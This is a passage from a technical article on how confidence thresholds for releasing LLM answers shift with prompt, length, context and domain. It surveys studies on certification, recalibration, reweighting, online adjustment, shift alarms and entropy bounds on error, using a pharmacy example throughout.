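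Kim and Kang added the parts of the prompt in steps to find out which ones mattered. The table gives averages over the 20 pairings, using the same answers throughout.

| Text in front of the answer | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question; the model's reply starts with "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Question and an instruction to give only a short guess; reply starts with "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
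| Full prompt; reply starts with "Answer:" | 0.612 | 0.709 |
| Full prompt without the request for a probability; reply starts with "Guess:" | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| Full prompt; reply starts with "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The instruction to give only a short guess made the biggest difference, probably because a model without it may well begin with a full sentence, which leaves little probability for a bare name or date. Between the last two rows, the scale of the scores changes but their ranking barely does. Suppose the pharmacy's developer removes the request for a probability because the gate only uses the token score. The average score would fall from 0.732 to 0.663, and a threshold of 0.7 would release fewer answers, even though the answers were just as good as before.

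Calibration error alone would not have revealed the problem, because it measures the size of the gap between score and accuracy but not its direction. The average ECE was 0.309 with the bare question and 0.308 with the full prompt, but the average score was below the accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairings with the bare question and above it in all 20 with the full prompt.

Recalibrating the scores under just one prompt doesn't work either. Kim and Kang fitted a recalibration curve to the scores from one prompt and applied it to the same answers' scores from the other. With isotonic regression, the Brier score worsened from 0.196 to 0.320 in one direction and from 0.170 to 0.319 in the other. Both results are worse than the 0.25 a system would get by giving every answer a probability of 0.5. A simpler S-shaped curve worsened the score less in one direction but about as much in the other.

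The shift was at least as large in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in base models, which have had no post-training, and the ranking improved in only 9 of 20 pairings there. It was also small for four of the five models on multiple-choice questions, where even the shorter prompt asked for only a letter. Kim and Kang did not test commercial models, long answers or models that reason before they answer.

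Kim and Kang's results also matter to an operator who uses one model to check answers from elsewhere. In the full prompt, answers the model had written under that prompt scored 0.187 higher on average than answers it had written to the same questions under another prompt. When Kim and Kang instead supplied the answer and asked only for a probability, the models' stated confidence was just 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for another model's plausible wrong answer. A threshold set on a model's own answers therefore doesn't carry over to answers it receives. Kim and Kang advise operators to set the threshold using the same prompt and source of answers that they will use in practice.

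### The same rule in three models

Some operators set the threshold at a percentile instead of a fixed number to try to avoid the problem of scale. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, applied one such rule to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered 4,000 short factual questions and could reply "I don't know". The gate flagged a question if the entropy of the first answer token was above the 90th percentile for that model's correct answers. It should therefore flag about 10% of each model's correct answers. Sadeghi and Becker used the flags to choose which questions to push towards "I don't know" by altering the model's hidden state, but the same rule could decide which answers to withhold.

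They sorted the wrong answers using five more samples per question. An uncertain error is a wrong answer that at most two of the samples repeat, and a confident error is one that at least four repeat. In both cases, none of the samples is correct.

| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 180 | 123 | 328 |
| Share flagged | 78% | 63% | 88% |
| Confident errors | 259 | 83 | 576 |
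| Share flagged | 22% | 24% | 41% |

Gemma's gate caught the largest share of both kinds of error, but it would still have had the highest error rate because Gemma made many more confident errors. If each gate releases 90% of the correct answers and everything else it doesn't flag, the two kinds of error alone make up about 24% of Llama's released answers, 20% of Qwen's and 40% of Gemma's. A percentile rule adjusts to each model's scale, but not to how often the model is wrong or how well the score ranks its answers.

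The models' confident errors also overlapped only partly. Gemma shared 63% of Qwen's confident errors, but Qwen shared only 9% of Gemma's. An operator who changes models can reuse the calibration questions but has to grade the new model's answers to them.

### Longer answers

Answer length matters most when a gate uses the product of the token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.98, the product is 0.82 after 10 tokens, 0.36 after 50 and 0.13 after 100. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, the gate releases answers of up to 17 tokens, sends those of 18 to 59 tokens for checking and withholds anything longer. A developer who asks the model to explain its answers in a sentence or two could make nearly all of them too long to release without checking.

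With length normalisation, the score in this example is 0.98 at every length. But uncertainty is rarely spread so evenly across the tokens of a real answer. Suppose the pharmacy's model gives a probability of 0.30 to the one token that names the mutation and 0.99 to every other token. The geometric average is then 0.55 for a two-token answer, 0.78 for a five-token answer and 0.97 for a fifty-token answer. The model is equally unsure of the mutation each time, but a gate at 0.7 stops only the shortest answer. Length normalisation can therefore replace the product's bias against long answers with a bias in their favour, because routine words raise the average.

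Longer outputs contain more errors, so removing every effect of length would be a mistake. Amit and colleagues studied how accuracy changes within an output, using a task in which the model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner. They edited earlier parts of the output to separate the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes. Length by itself reduced accuracy, but 95% of the estimated drop came within the first 67 items. Earlier mistakes mattered more. Across their tasks, when 15% of the preceding items were wrong, the next one was correct only about half the time. Accuracy therefore falls early and then levels off unless mistakes accumulate. In contrast, a product of probabilities keeps falling as the output gets longer, and a geometric average need not fall at all.

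This may be why no single formula did best in their comparison. The sum of the log-probabilities, which ranks outputs exactly as the product does, was best at ranking correct items above incorrect ones. The maximum probability was best calibrated, by a tiny margin. These results are for single items and lines within long outputs, not whole answers of different lengths, so they are only indirect evidence about length normalisation. Bakman and colleagues found in 2025 that scores designed for short answers can be adapted to long ones but work less well there. Neither study set a threshold on a length-normalised score at one answer length and tested it at another.

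An operator could instead split a long answer into pieces and gate each piece. Amit and colleagues found this difficult with very small pieces. Within a single output, AUROC for individual items was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models, which is little better than chance. When they pooled outputs, whole lines were significantly easier to rank than individual items. For an answer that lists several drugs, scoring each line is therefore a better starting point than scoring each number.

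### Longer contexts

The text before the question can also grow, as a conversation continues or a user pastes in a document. Bakman and colleagues tested the effect of earlier conversation on 19 scores, using Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. They placed three earlier questions, with the model's answers, before each of 1,000 trivia or maths questions, taking the earlier questions either from the same subject or from the other one. This did little or no harm to the ranking for any score except one based on the model's attention patterns. With GPT-4o mini on maths problems, earlier maths questions improved the scores based on token probabilities.

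The experiment measured ranking with the prediction rejection ratio, which tracks how accuracy rises as a gate rejects more of the least certain answers. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. Like AUROC, the ratio depends only on the order of the scores. If three earlier questions had halved every score, the ratio would be the same, but a gate that releases answers scoring above 0.7 would release nothing. The experiment therefore shows that a short conversation usually preserves the ranking, but not whether a threshold set without that conversation still works.

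In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) found direct evidence that context can shift the scale of stated confidence. They removed the last 64 tokens from reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written about maths problems, then asked the model how confident it was in the partial solution, with different amounts of irrelevant text (Shakespeare's plays) before the problem. The table gives the share of solutions that received the highest possible confidence.

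| Where the reasoning came from | No added text | 128 tokens added | 16,000 tokens added | Earlier conversation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Problem after irrelevant text | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |

Each row follows the same reasoning from left to right, so the solutions did not improve as the confidence rose. A gate that released only answers with the highest confidence would have released about twice as many solutions from the second row when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare preceded them. Rodionov and colleagues don't report how many of the extra solutions were wrong.

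Other results in the same study suggest that confidence should fall, not rise, as the context gets longer. When irrelevant text came before the problem, all five main models reasoned for less time, and their accuracy on a set of Olympiad problems fell by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, cut its reasoning from about 28,800 tokens to 16,400, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Qwen3-32B was also less likely to check its work. When it continued the same nearly finished reasoning, it stopped within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time without the added text and 46% of the time after 16,000 tokens of it. Asking for maximum effort did not stop the reasoning from getting shorter.

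Long conversations also change how readily a model declines to answer, which acts as a gate inside the model. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions at the end of conversations of 1 to 21 turns, and let them answer "I don't know". The earlier turns were procedural remarks in some conversations, while in others they covered related topics, mentioned invented terms or pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

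As conversations grew longer, Phi-4-mini became more likely to say "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer, whatever the earlier turns contained. DeepSeek 7B also became more likely to do so, except when the earlier turns were procedural remarks, which made it less likely. Qwen2.5-7B became more likely to do so after procedural remarks and less likely otherwise. In misleading conversations, Qwen's accuracy also fell with length, so it made more mistakes and said "I don't know" less often. An operator therefore can't predict even the direction of the change from the number of turns.

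In *UT-ACA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with documents of 171,000 to 400,000 tokens. Their system looks up more of the document whenever the model seems unsure of the next token. In a test of detecting uncertain tokens, the gap between the two highest logits was right 56% of the time, compared with 83% for a detector trained on the model's hidden states. They trained a separate detector for each model.

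None of these studies set a threshold at one context length and then measured the error rate of the accepted answers at another. The evidence on stated confidence suggests that a threshold may not carry over, but there is no published figure for how much the error rate would change. If a question doesn't depend on the earlier text, an operator can, as a precaution, ask for the confidence in a fresh conversation that contains only the question and the answer. This keeps the form of the context the same every time, as long as the threshold is also set on scores collected this way.

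### A test before reusing a threshold

After a change of model, prompt or length, an operator can test the old threshold as follows.

1. Write down everything that produces the score, and compare it with the record from when the threshold was set. The list should include the model version, the full prompt with its chat template, the words just before the answer, the reasoning setting and the formula that combines the token probabilities.
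2. Run about 200 recent questions through the old and new systems, and count how many answers each one releases, checks and withholds. This needs no grading. A large difference shows that the threshold now does something else. Similar counts are not enough to keep it, because the new system may release just as many answers with more errors among them.
3. Plot the release rate against answer length and context length. If it climbs or falls steeply, test short and long texts separately.
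4. Grade a fixed number of answers that the new system releases at the old threshold. For a 5% error target with 95% confidence, the threshold passes if at most 3 of 153 are wrong.
5. If the threshold fails, grade a sample of all the new answers, including the withheld ones, and compute AUROC. If it is close to its old value, choose and certify a new threshold. If it is much lower, look for a better score first.

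The fourth step tests a single threshold, so it needs no correction for multiple testing, but the operator must decide in advance how many answers to grade. Stopping as soon as the count looks good enough would repeat the flaw in CIC's scan and pass bad thresholds too often.

The test is strict, so a threshold that meets the target can still fail. A gate with a true error rate of 1% passes about 93% of the time, but one with a rate of 2%, which also meets the target, passes about 63% of the time. Grading more answers makes a good threshold less likely to fail. If the operator tests long and short texts separately, they need 153 released answers from each group.

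## Testing and repairing a threshold in a specialised domain

Suppose a gate releases 80% of a model's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers the gate releases 720 of the 900 correct ones and 20 of the 100 wrong ones. The accepted-answer error rate is 20/740, or 2.7%. In a specialised domain where the model is right only half the time, the same gate releases 400 of the 500 correct answers and 100 of the 500 wrong ones, for an error rate of 20%. AUROC is the same in both cases because the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones equally well. Only the base rate, the share of answers that are wrong before gating, differs.

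When Alves and Vermeersch applied their probe, without retraining, to six new sets of questions, the model's accuracy fell from 81% to 65%. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate's error rate rose from 5% to 12%. The model's lower accuracy explains most of this increase. On the original questions, the gate had released 76% of the correct answers and 18% of the wrong ones. Had those shares stayed the same, the drop in accuracy alone would have raised the error rate to 11%. The probe's scores also shifted, which at this threshold mainly made the gate stricter, so it released only 63% of the correct answers.

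Results on the six sets varied widely around the average. The threshold was too loose for BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The model was right 73% of the time on this set, so the base rate alone would give an error rate of 8%, but the published results imply about 14% because the gate released roughly a third of the wrong answers. The threshold was far too strict for questions from school science textbooks, where the gate released only about a fifth of the correct answers, although AUROC was still 0.82.

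A stricter threshold can lower the error rate again, but the base rate limits how many answers it can release. Kotte (2026) shows in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* that if a share μ of answers is wrong and the target error rate is α, the gate must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all answers. Even a perfect score, which withholds only wrong answers, can't do better. With 35% of answers wrong and a 5% target, the minimum is 32%. Alves and Vermeersch's probe had to withhold 79% of answers to the new questions, even with a threshold chosen on those same answers, compared with 38% on the original questions. An operator can estimate μ from about 50 graded answers, which is enough to tell whether a target is hopeless before grading a full calibration set.

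### Moving thresholds between question sets

Bakman and colleagues tested how well thresholds transfer between datasets for 19 uncertainty scores on Llama 3 8B and 16 of those scores on GPT-4o mini. They set each threshold on 500 questions from either TriviaQA, Natural Questions (questions people typed into a search engine) or GSM8K (school maths problems), then tested it on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They repeated the experiment five times.

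They measured average recall error, where recall is the share of wrong answers that the gate catches. For each target recall r*, they found a threshold that reached it on the calibration questions, measured the recall r on the test questions, and recorded |r* − r|. The average recall error is the mean of these gaps over 1,001 targets from 0 to 1. A value of 0.10 means that recall differs from its target by 10 percentage points on average. The table gives the results for six scores.

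| Score | Llama: TriviaQA | Llama: Natural Questions | Llama: GSM8K | GPT-4o mini: TriviaQA | GPT-4o mini: Natural Questions | GPT-4o mini: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| LARS (trained on token probabilities) | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.289 |
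| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| INSIDE (uses hidden states) | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 | – | – | – |

P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. On Llama, it was as reliable as semantic entropy when the calibration questions came from TriviaQA, so an operator who compared the two using only TriviaQA would have had no reason to prefer semantic entropy. With maths questions, however, the error rose to 0.255 for P(True) and only 0.073 for semantic entropy. Only four of the 19 scores had an error below 0.10 in every setting.

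With GPT-4o mini, thresholds for several scores worked better on TriviaQA when they were calibrated on another dataset than when they were calibrated on TriviaQA itself. This may be because the model makes few mistakes on TriviaQA, which leaves few wrong answers in the calibration sample for estimating recall.

Average recall error also doesn't reflect the base rate, because recall is calculated only over wrong answers. A threshold could keep its intended recall in a new domain, yet the error rate among accepted answers could still be much higher, as in the opening example. The figures therefore understate the problem for an operator who has promised an error rate.

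Some thresholds do transfer between datasets. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) sets thresholds on LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers, and tests them on another, FactScore. The error rates stay broadly in line with their targets, though the results are less favourable than on LongFact. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trains a probe on one set of maths problems to decide when a model should give up, and the probe works nearly as well on another set. That comparison holds abstention rates equal, so it is better evidence that the probe's ranking transfers than that its threshold does. Both papers test transfer between datasets with the same kind of task, which is a weaker test than moving from trivia to medicine.

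### Confidence in science, medicine and finance

A model's confidence can also be less informative in one subject than in another. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measures the fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct that is removed by knowing its average token log-probability. The fraction is zero if the log-probability gives no information about correctness and one if it determines whether the answer is correct. Cacioli divided TriviaQA questions by subject and tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters.

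Science and technology had the lowest value of six subjects for every model. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.079 there and 0.275 on popular culture, while the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.140 and 0.345. A gate tested mostly on questions about films and sport would therefore perform worse on technical questions than it did in the test. All of these were trivia questions, so the gap could be larger or smaller for questions that specialists ask.

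In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to find the names of people, organisations and places in company filings, then tested them on other filings, financial news and general tweets. Their main language model, with half a billion parameters, made at least one mistake in 34% of the sentences from filings, 59% of those from news and about 95% of the tweets.

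On filings, keeping the 40% of sentences with the most confident extractions cut the error rate below 2%. On news, even a much stricter gate left mistakes in 15–25% of the accepted sentences. On tweets, no score could pick out a usefully large group of sentences that were mostly correct. The table gives the AUROC of each score, with a conventional tagging model in the last row.

| Score | Filings | Financial news | Tweets |
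|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Average probability of the name | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |
| Tagging model's highest probability | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 |

Average token probability was the best language-model confidence score on filings but the worst of the three on tweets. The output has a fixed data format, so most of its tokens are brackets and labels that are easy to predict in any domain. Their high probabilities mask uncertainty about the name, and the average stayed above 0.9 on tweets even for wrong outputs. Agreement between samples performed better on average, but on news and tweets its accuracy dropped in the highest-confidence group, which is the group a strict gate releases.

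Zheng and colleagues compare the tagging model's fall with an earlier result on question answering. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath and colleagues (2020) showed that a model's own probabilities become unreliable outside the domain it was trained on, and they trained a separate calibrator to decide when to answer. Their rule of choosing every threshold on data from the original domain and keeping it fixed when testing on the new one is still a good one.

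### Why a certified threshold fails too

Certification accounts for chance variation in the labelled sample, but it assumes that future answers come from the same source. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption in a controlled test on school science questions, with a 10% error target. The calibration set had equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, but half of the test questions were hard and 17% were easy.

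The error rate at the chosen threshold exceeded the target in 47% of trials with Qwen3-4B and 32% with Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these failures had a cause other than the shift, since 11% of Qwen trials exceeded the target without any shift. The procedure tries 100 thresholds without correcting for that number, much as CIC's algorithm does. The error rate measured on a limited test set also varies by chance.

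Salem and colleagues had defined hard questions as those on which the model's own confidence score was low, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they defined difficulty by another model's confidence instead, the failure rate was still 31% for Qwen and 36% for Llama.

A short derivation gives the highest error rate that a shift in the data can cause among accepted answers. Let η be the total variation distance between the distributions of the calibration data and the new data. This is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event, or equivalently the smallest share of outputs that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. An output here includes its question, answer, score and grade. Let π be the acceptance rate on the old data, r the true error rate among accepted answers there, and r′ the same error rate after the shift.

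Give each output a value of 1 − r′ if the gate releases it and it is wrong, −r′ if the gate releases it and it is correct, and 0 if the gate holds it back. On the new data, these values average zero, by the definition of r′. On the old data, they average π(r − r′). The highest and lowest values are 1 apart, so the two averages can differ by at most η. Therefore

r′ ≤ r + η/π.

Suppose the pharmacy's gate releases half of all answers, and 2% of the released answers are wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, it releases 500, including 10 wrong ones. If η is 0.05, up to 50 released answers that used to be correct could now be wrong. That would make up to 60 wrong answers out of 500, or 12%.

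The division by π makes strict gates more vulnerable. With the same η, the error rate of a gate that releases only 10% of answers could rise by 50 percentage points. If the error rate starts at 2% and must stay below 5%, η can be at most 0.015 for the pharmacy's gate and 0.003 for the stricter one.

The bound describes a worst case in which every change affects a released answer and makes it wrong. In the opening example, the drop from 90% to 50% accuracy gives an η of 0.4, and the bound allows an error rate of 57%, whereas the actual rate is 20%. An operator also can't compute η without grades from the new domain. The bound is useful mainly for finding how small a change could push the error rate above the promised level.

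### New labels and separate thresholds

The available repairs rest on different assumptions and need different amounts of labelling.

| Repair | What has to be true | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample | Future outputs resemble the new sample | Usually 100 or more from the new domain |
| Threshold per domain | Each domain stays stable, and the gate can tell them apart | A separate sample for every domain |
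| Reweighting | The model is as likely as before to be wrong on any given question, and the weights are accurate | None, but many unlabelled questions |
| Online adjustment | Change is gradual and grades arrive quickly | A continuous supply |
| Shift alarm | The change is visible without grades | None until the alarm sounds |

Labelling a fresh sample requires the fewest assumptions, because it measures the new base rate and ranking directly. Salem and colleagues tested how large the sample must be by moving Llama from MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, to the school science questions. The old threshold released 29% of the science answers. With a 10% target, 25 new labels were too few to certify any threshold. The gate released 28% of answers with 50 labels, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500.

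Adding the old labels to the new ones helped only while new labels were scarce. With 50 new labels, the pooled threshold released 34% of answers, compared with 28% for the new labels alone. With 100 or more, pooling withheld more answers than it released. With 500, the pooled threshold released only 42%, because the harder MMLU-Pro questions made the science answers look riskier than they were. If the old domain had been easier than the new one, pooling could have made the gate too loose.

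In another test, Salem and colleagues moved thresholds from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, and the gate released nothing under any of the repairs. They conclude that thresholds can't transfer between such tasks, but setting the threshold with 500 fresh TriviaQA labels, which involves no transfer, also failed. The models or their scores were probably too weak on TriviaQA to meet a 10% target at all.

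The accuracy of fresh labels depends on the grader. Cacioli had to correct an earlier version of the subject study because, for one model, its automatic grader rejected 53% of the answers that people judged correct. The grader often rejected answers that gave the right name inside a longer sentence.

Setting a separate threshold for each domain protects against changes in the mix of domains. If the error rate is below 5% for adult medicines and below 5% for children's doses, it is below 5% for any mix of the two. In Salem and colleagues' test with too many hard questions, separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions cut the failure rate from 47% to zero for Qwen and from 32% to zero for Llama. The rate fell only from 15% to 11% for Gemma 3 4B, because its scores ranked answers poorly.

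To certify ten domains together at a 5% target, with 95% confidence and one threshold each, an operator needs at least 104 labelled, accepted answers from every domain, and 104 is enough only if all of them are correct. Salem and colleagues ease this requirement by arranging groups in a tree. If a group has too few labels, or its threshold rejects an answer, the gate applies the threshold of the larger group above it. They calibrate that threshold only on answers the smaller groups did not accept, since those tend to be harder. On the science questions this method never exceeded the target in 500 trials with Qwen or Llama, but it cut Qwen's acceptance rate from 85% to 48% and Llama's from 70% to 48%.

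### Reweighting the old labels

Reweighting reuses the old calibration set, without grading new answers, by counting some answers more than others. In an earlier example, 90% of the pharmacy's released answers concerned adult medicines, with 3% wrong, and 10% concerned children's doses, with 20% wrong. Suppose the pharmacy starts serving a children's ward and the share of answers about children's doses grows to 30%. Each old answer about adults then gets a weight of 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and each one about children gets 0.3/0.1, or 3. The weighted error rate is 8.1%, compared with 4.7% before.

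The method assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of questions changes but the chance of a wrong answer to any particular question doesn't. A revised dosing guideline would violate this assumption, because a previously correct answer could now be wrong.

Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. If the old set contains 600 released answers, 540 about adults and 60 about children, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 415 equally weighted answers. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) adds that large weights may require larger samples, and that capping the weights makes the estimate less variable but generally biased.

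The weights are simple here because the pharmacist can count two kinds of question. Usually an operator has to estimate the weights from text. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies gates that must meet an error target and also release a minimum share of answers. It shows that if the operator knows only that the weights stay below some limit, no procedure can reliably certify both requirements in every case, however large the samples. Certification becomes possible if the operator divides questions into groups in advance and the model's chance of error within each group stays the same.

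Liu and colleagues tested their method in 1,024 simulated settings. It certified a threshold in 583 of them when it had the true weights, but in only 8 when it had to estimate the weights. They detected no violations in either case. A simpler method that used estimates without a safety margin violated its guarantees in at least 662 settings. When they tried to transfer a certificate from questions about Wikipedia passages to questions about news articles, their procedure did not issue one.

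Salem and colleagues also tried reweighting when they moved Llama to school science questions. Reweighting raised the acceptance rate from 29% to 38%, while 100 new labels raised it to 56%. Reweighting is therefore worth trying when grading is very expensive and the change is an obvious shift between known groups.

### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

Online adjustment moves the threshold a little after each grade arrives. For a gate that releases answers scoring above a threshold t, a suitable rule is

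t ← t + γ(e − α),

where α is the target, γ is the step size, and e is 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was correct. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, each wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.0095 and each correct one lowers it by 0.0005.

The gate adjusts its threshold in response to mistakes that users may already have seen. If the error rate among released answers suddenly rises to 20%, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 takes about 67 graded answers, including 13 wrong ones, and longer if the error rate falls during the adjustment. A larger step changes the threshold faster but makes it fluctuate more when nothing has changed.

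Kotte tested a version of this rule that also sets e to 0 whenever the gate withholds an answer. Over time, that version controls the share of all outputs that are both released and wrong, which is the weaker quantity that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues bound. Updating only after released answers targets the right quantity, the share of released answers that are wrong. But if the threshold rises so far that the gate releases nothing, the operator receives no more grades and the threshold stops changing, so the operator has to grade some withheld answers too.

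Under gradual change, Kotte's rule cut the share of cases that missed the target from 60% to 4%. When Kotte moved thresholds between datasets whose base error rate was above the target, both the rule and a fixed threshold failed on 14 of 16 transfers, and none of seven step sizes helped. However, the printed formula has the wrong sign, so it would loosen the gate after every error. If the experiments used that formula, their results are weak evidence about the corrected rule.

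Kotte also tested a monitor that receives a grade for every output, whether released or withheld. It certified none of the 16 transfers, and it still released 65–97% of outputs on data where the target was achievable. This is safer, but an operator who can grade every output has little need for a gate.

### What an alarm can detect

A shift alarm compares recent questions, answers or scores with older ones and alerts the operator when they differ. It doesn't need graded answers, so it can run all the time, but it can't detect a change in how often answers with a given score are correct if the questions, answers and scores stay the same. Suppose a new guideline halves the maximum dose of a drug. The pharmacy's users ask the same questions as before, and the model gives the same answers with the same scores. Some of those answers are now wrong, but the alarm doesn't go off because the data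 it compares haven't changed.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested alarms and certified thresholds together. Its system uses a language model to choose between listed options, such as the topic of a news story. A small classifier estimates the risk of each decision from the options' probabilities and other signals, and the system certifies a threshold on this risk with the method from *Learn then Test*. The system also measures how far each input lies from familiar data and can apply a stricter threshold to unfamiliar inputs.

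The tests covered two sizes of Qwen3 under nine kinds of shift, including bank customers' requests, financial tweets, academic questions and reordered options. Three training runs for each shift gave 27 tests per model. The table shows how often each method exceeded a 10% error target, and its average acceptance and error rates.

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B: target missed | Released | Wrong | Qwen3-4B: target missed | Released | Wrong |
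|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, certified | 15 of 27 | 43% | 16.0% | 5 of 27 | 56% | 7.7% |
| Conformal prediction sets | 14 of 27 | 54% | 24.5% | 9 of 27 | 74% | 12.1% |
| Learned risk score, certified | 5 of 27 | 38% | 6.4% | 3 of 27 | 56% | 4.8% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 4 of 27 | 33% | 5.2% | 6 of 27 | 60% | 6.2% |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter threshold for all | 3 of 27 | 33% | 5.8% | 2 of 27 | 53% | 3.8% |

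The biggest improvement came from the learned score. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single threshold on the highest probability transfers badly between tasks with 4 options and tasks with 77, whereas their score accounts for the number of options. Using a separate threshold for unfamiliar inputs made little difference. The method in the last row did best. It applies the stricter of two thresholds to every input, one certified on the original tasks and one on two other labelled tasks. Saeed and colleagues chose this method after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

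When all the inputs switched to a new domain, an alarm based on their distance from familiar data detected 97–98% of the changes within about a dozen inputs. Alarms based on confidence or distance detected only 0–1% of changes that affected just the frequencies of the correct options. A test that compared how often the model chose each option with the old frequencies detected 95% of these changes for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one, after about 36 inputs, but it also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of streams without a shift. A system that writes free text would have to sort its answers into categories before using such a test.

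SHIFT-JEV switches to the stricter threshold after an alarm, but this may not protect users even when the alarm is correct. On MMLU, a set of academic questions on which the models were often confidently wrong, the switch reduced the share of streams that exceeded the 10% target from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. By contrast, the change in option frequencies that most alarms missed did not lower average accuracy. An alarm measures how much the data have changed, which can be quite different from how much harm the change does.

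SHIFT-JEV can also retrain the model on labelled answers from the new domain, keeping the update only if it clearly improves accuracy on held-out questions. This raised the smaller model's accuracy on bank customers' requests from about 19% to 55%. But when Saeed and colleagues certified new thresholds with 160 labels per domain, the gate still released none of the smaller model's answers to those requests. On the original tasks, the gate released 64.5% of that model's answers, with 11.6% wrong, missing the 10% target. The larger model met the target on those tasks, with 4.7% wrong.

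To detect a change in correctness, an operator has to keep grading a random sample of released answers. Suppose the pharmacist grades 50 a month and investigates if four or more are wrong. With a true error rate of 2%, this rule raises a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate jumps to 12%, as in the worst case above, the rule detects the change in the first month about 87% of the time.

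## Turning entropy into a bound on error

Certifying, repairing and monitoring a threshold all require graded answers, but information theory provides a way to calculate one without them. If a gate has the exact probability of every possible answer, the entropy of those probabilities gives an upper bound on the chance that the most probable answer is wrong. The mathematics is exact, but a deployed gate has only an estimate of the entropy, and the model's probabilities may not match how often its answers are correct.

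### From entropy to a ceiling on error

Let the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, with p₁ the largest, and let π = 1 − p₁ be the chance that the top answer is wrong. The entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. One bit equals 0.693 nats.

The uncertainty about the answer has two parts. One is whether the top answer is right, which has the binary entropy h(π) = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂(1 − π). The other arises only if the top answer is wrong, and it is the entropy of the remaining answers, H_rest. Therefore

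H = h(π) + π × H_rest,

and since H_rest can't be negative, H is at least h(π).

Suppose that H is at most h(ε), for some error limit ε below one half. Then h(π) is also at most h(ε). Binary entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit as π goes from 0 to one half, then falls, so π is either at most ε or at least 1 − ε. The second case is impossible because if π were above one half, every answer would have a probability below one half and a surprise of more than 1 bit. H would then be more than 1 bit, but h(ε) is below 1 bit. The top answer is therefore wrong with probability at most ε.

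For a 5% limit, h(0.05) is 0.286, so a gate should release an answer only if the entropy is at most 0.286 bits. A looser threshold could let the error exceed 5%. If the pharmacy's model gives KRAS G12C a probability of 0.95 and G12D the other 0.05, the entropy equals h(0.05) and the error is already 5%.

Hellman and Raviv proved a simpler rule in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970). For any number of answers, the error is at most half the entropy in bits. Others had published similar bounds in the 1960s, and *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012) names Kovalevskij, in 1965, as possibly the first. For a single question, the simpler rule gives a weaker bound. At 0.286 bits, it limits the error to 14.3% instead of 5%.

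When entropy is averaged over many questions, however, the upper bound on the error rate is half the average entropy. Suppose a vendor reports that released answers have an average entropy of 0.286 bits. This could happen if 28.6% of them are even splits between two answers, with 1 bit each, and the rest have zero entropy. Half of the even splits would be wrong, for an error rate of 14.3%. To keep the error at 5%, the gate has to apply the threshold to each answer rather than to the average.

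Hellman and Raviv also combined their rule with Chow's reject option for questions with two possible answers. If a system releases an answer only when its probability is at least 0.95, the share of all questions that it answers wrongly is at most 0.175 times the average entropy, compared with 0.5 times without the reject option. As with conformal abstention, this guarantee is weaker than a limit on the accepted-answer error rate.

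### Fano's inequality and the gap between the bounds

The same split of the entropy gives a limit in the other direction. If there are M possible answers, the remaining M − 1 have an entropy of at most log₂(M − 1), so

H ≤ h(π) + π log₂(M − 1).

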